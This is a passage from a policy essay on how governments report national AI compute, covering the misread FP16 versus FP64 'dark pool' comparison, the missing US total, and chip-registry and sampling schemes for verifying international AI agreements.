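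It is equally hard to tell from the figures who controls the compute. The UAE's gigawatts will mostly serve American companies, and China's total excludes the chips that its developers rent abroad. None of the five figures separates military from civilian use. An analyst estimating how much compute the Chinese or Emirati armed forces have could not set a sensible upper limit below the national total.

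Other states have no right to request clarification of these figures and announcements. When China's official compute series jumped eightfold in early 2025, foreign governments could only guess at the reason from the documents Beijing had published. By contrast, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that doubts another member's compliance can request clarification, and the other must answer within ten days.

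Governments can also stop publishing at any time. According to TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra, quoted in The Star, Chinese institutions used to enter the ranking enthusiastically but stopped submitting their best machines as tensions with the United States rose. If publishing the national AI total became similarly disadvantageous, Beijing could stop that too, probably when other governments most wanted the information.

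### The "dark pool" of April 2026

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared China's official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the country's computing power on the TOP500 list and found the official figure more than 6,000 times higher. It reported that some experts thought this could point to a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than China's public reports suggested.

Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives about 0.3 EFLOPS for the Chinese machines on the TOP500 list. But the TOP500 measures speed in FP64, while the Chinese total adds up peak speeds in FP16. An A100's peak speed in FP16 is 16 times its peak in FP64, so the difference in number format alone can produce a large gap between the two figures.

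The article acknowledged that the two figures were "not directly comparable" because the Chinese figure used a simpler kind of calculation. It estimated that 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to 120 to 230 on the TOP500's standard. This 8- to 16-fold reduction lowers the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730.

Even the adjusted range is probably too high. Nvidia gave the H20 almost no FP64 performance, about 1 TFLOPS compared with 148 in FP16. The H20s that ChinaTalk counted in China therefore add up to roughly 220 EFLOPS in FP16 but only 1.5 in FP64.

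Most of the remaining gap between the ministry's figure and the TOP500 total comes from differences in what they cover. The ministry tries to count AI hardware throughout the country, whereas entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, so the list is not an estimate of China's AI capacity. IDC's forecast for 2025 is a better comparison, and the ministry's figure was less than twice that forecast.

The capacity was not "dark" either, since the evidence for it was a figure that a vice-minister's ministry had just announced. The article treated this disclosure as a sign of concealment. In a tense relationship that is a serious mistake, because a government that sees its figures used this way has less reason to publish the next one.

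A one-line note beside the figure could have prevented the comparison: "peak FP16 speed of AI chips in data centres across mainland China, 31 March 2026". A reporter who read it would have known the number format and the coverage, and would have had little reason to compare the figure with the TOP500. The National Data Administration had already used the FP16 label for its own March total, so the ministry needed only to copy it. This newspaper already understood half of the problem, and a note can't stop an editor from choosing a dramatic headline, but it would have made the error much easier for readers to spot.

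### The missing American total

The largest gap in the public record is the United States, which has more AI hardware than any other country and publishes no national total. The Star attributes this to private ownership and differing standards of measurement. Those are real obstacles, but Chinese companies also own much of China's hardware, and officials there collected the figures by requiring operators to fill in a form.

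Without an official figure, estimates of the United States' share of world capacity range from 50 to 75 per cent. The difference is about 5 million H100-equivalents, three times China's official total for the end of 2025. A Chinese analyst trying to measure the United States' lead would have to rely on estimates by foreign researchers.

Estimates of US compute by research groups such as Epoch AI are in some ways more informative than China's single number, because they cover named companies and individual buildings. But no American official vouches for them, and companies can refuse to provide missing information. ChinaTalk asked all four major US cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would answer. It could only hope that the US government had a better estimate in secret.

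The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has come closest to an official survey. In March, it launched three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It planned to ask each company about the energy use of at least one site, so the answers can't add up to a total even for those regions.

In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA said it planned to run a second group of pilots in at least three more states, finish both groups by 30 September, and then develop a mandatory national survey. The pilots collect data on electricity consumption, floor space, cooling and servers, but the letter doesn't mention AI chips. Unless the mandatory survey covers chips, the United States will have the same problem as the EU, whose database of data centres contains power figures but no chip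 counts.

Two bills in Congress take a similar approach. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 would let the EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency collect data centres' annual electricity use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. The U.S. House's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026), introduced in July, would direct a Commerce Department official to survey data centres' resource use. Both respond to worries about electricity and other local costs, and neither appears designed to produce a total for AI compute.

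A third bill asks for such a total, but for China. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), from the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner, would require annual reports to Congress on China's "aggregate artificial intelligence computational capacity". The reports would also cover:

- the number and types of chips that the five most capable Chinese organisations use
- the countries and companies that supplied China's computing capacity
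- the location, energy capacity and computing capacity of data centres for advanced AI
- the speed of Chinese chips "at relevant precision levels", along with their memory and the links between them

The bill is useful evidence of what one government wants to know about another. China already publishes an aggregate figure, but the senators evidently don't consider it enough. They ask for the number format, the largest owners and the locations, which the Chinese announcements omit. No public American document provides all this information about the United States.

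### What a compute declaration would contain

National compute totals don't show where AI chips are, how their owners use them, or what the resulting AI systems can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, lists these as three things it would help to know when verifying an AI agreement between states (MIRI's *Summary* (2026)).

The longer paper behind that summary, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, sets out a low-tech scheme in which each country would report the location of every data centre that houses AI chips, identify and count the chips, and keep a registry of their owners. Inspectors would then visit and check a random sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would also have governments report each chip's technical specifications and unique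 identifier, and the machines that make the chips. Governments would report all this to an international organisation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declarations of ownership from declarations of use. The first would cover large clusters, and the second would cover what ran on them, including model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data and code. Companies guard that material closely, so the scheme relies on technology that lets a verifier test it without taking a copy.

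By that standard, the existing figures are fragments of an ownership declaration:

| What a declaration would include | What governments publish now |
|---|---|
| Location of each large site | The UK names the sites of its public machines; China publishes no full list |
| Number and model of chips at each site | Available for some public supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI and JUPITER; India gives them by provider, not by site |
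| Owner of the chips | India names its providers; the launch statements for Stargate UAE don't identify the owner |
| Unique identifier for each chip | Nothing |
| Use of large clusters | Counts of approved projects in India and the UK, but no record of what ran |
| Access for foreign inspectors | Nothing |

The details in the second and fourth rows let an inspector test a declaration by checking a small number of chips. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 5,000 elsewhere. An inspector picks 59 entries from the list at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 59 are present is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 had been moved, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share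 of chips missing, so 59 would also be enough at a site of a million chips if 50,000 were missing.

The method needs identifiers that the operator can't fake, or staff could show an inspector the same chip twice. It also needs a list of chips, because an inspector who knew only that China had 2,592 EFLOPS would have nothing to sample from.

Sampling would not reveal undeclared sites, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden clusters as a separate task that could draw on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors at declared sites also check that total computing power stays below an agreed threshold and that only approved chip models are in use. A confidence-building measure without agreed limits wouldn't need either check.

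Much of the basic information already exists. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip ownership and location as highly feasible within a year, given the political will. China is arguably closest to having one, because its 2025 survey collected chip counts from operators, and Shanghai's register includes sites that could hold only about 200 H100s. Those sites are much smaller than the clusters of thousands of chips that mainly concern Baker and colleagues, or the sites of about 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart worry developers could link for one large training run. Beijing could therefore prepare an ownership declaration without a new survey of small sites, although outsiders would still have to check it.

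### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would be the obvious place to exchange compute figures, but compute is not among its published topics. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' summaries. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The summaries are nearly identical, though the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text calls it AI.

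Even the incident channel lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a fuller list of topics on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Compute figures could help prevent one, but he didn't mention them. The governments haven't published a full agenda, so officials may have discussed them privately.

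The United States and China might avoid declaring their compute in detail because a Chinese declaration would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and the two countries still disagree about those controls. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls as an issue the two sides still have to address. Incident alerts are easier to agree on because neither side has to reveal what it owns.

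### Would fuller disclosure be dangerous?

A government might reasonably object that a proper declaration would help its rivals. China has the most to lose, because smuggled chips supply about a third of the compute in the country, by Epoch AI's median estimate. American investigators could use a list of chip models by site to see which restricted products had arrived and where, and to trace the suppliers. Beijing could avoid this by declaring only each site's total speed, but inspectors would then find it much harder to check the figure, and no wording of the declaration would remove that conflict while the export controls remain.

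The United States would reveal less than most states by publishing an official compute total, because researchers have already published estimates for its largest companies and located many of their biggest data centres. The total would mainly narrow the range of those estimates, though a full list of sites would also reveal smaller and more sensitive ones.

The other objection is that a list of data centres is also a list of targets. Baker and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk, and that states can deter attacks and shield their sites. They also consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive than declarations of use, because a rival gains little directly from knowing where a data centre is, whereas stolen model weights are immediately valuable.

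The Cold War precedent fits the United States and China fairly well, since both can retaliate against an attack and each side's intelligence agencies probably already know the other's largest sites. The precedent fits the Gulf badly. Iran has already hit data centres there, and the UAE can't threaten Iran the way one superpower could threaten another. Iran would also be outside any agreement between Washington and Abu Dhabi.

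Secrecy offers only limited protection, however. Iran's armed forces mapped the supposed location of Stargate UAE without an official address, and a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is very hard to hide from satellites. Secrecy better protects smaller sites and the underground halls that Emirati officials have considered.

Secrecy often does the least to protect the sites most worth declaring. Governments could also exchange their lists of sites confidentially, which is how Baker and colleagues expect declarations to work. The public would learn nothing new, but each government could compare the other's list with its own intelligence.

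Publishing a count of sites by size would be safer than publishing a list of addresses. China already reports how many sites have more than 10,000 AI chips. If it also reported how many have more than 100,000, other governments could judge how many sites were capable of the largest training runs, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about their locations.
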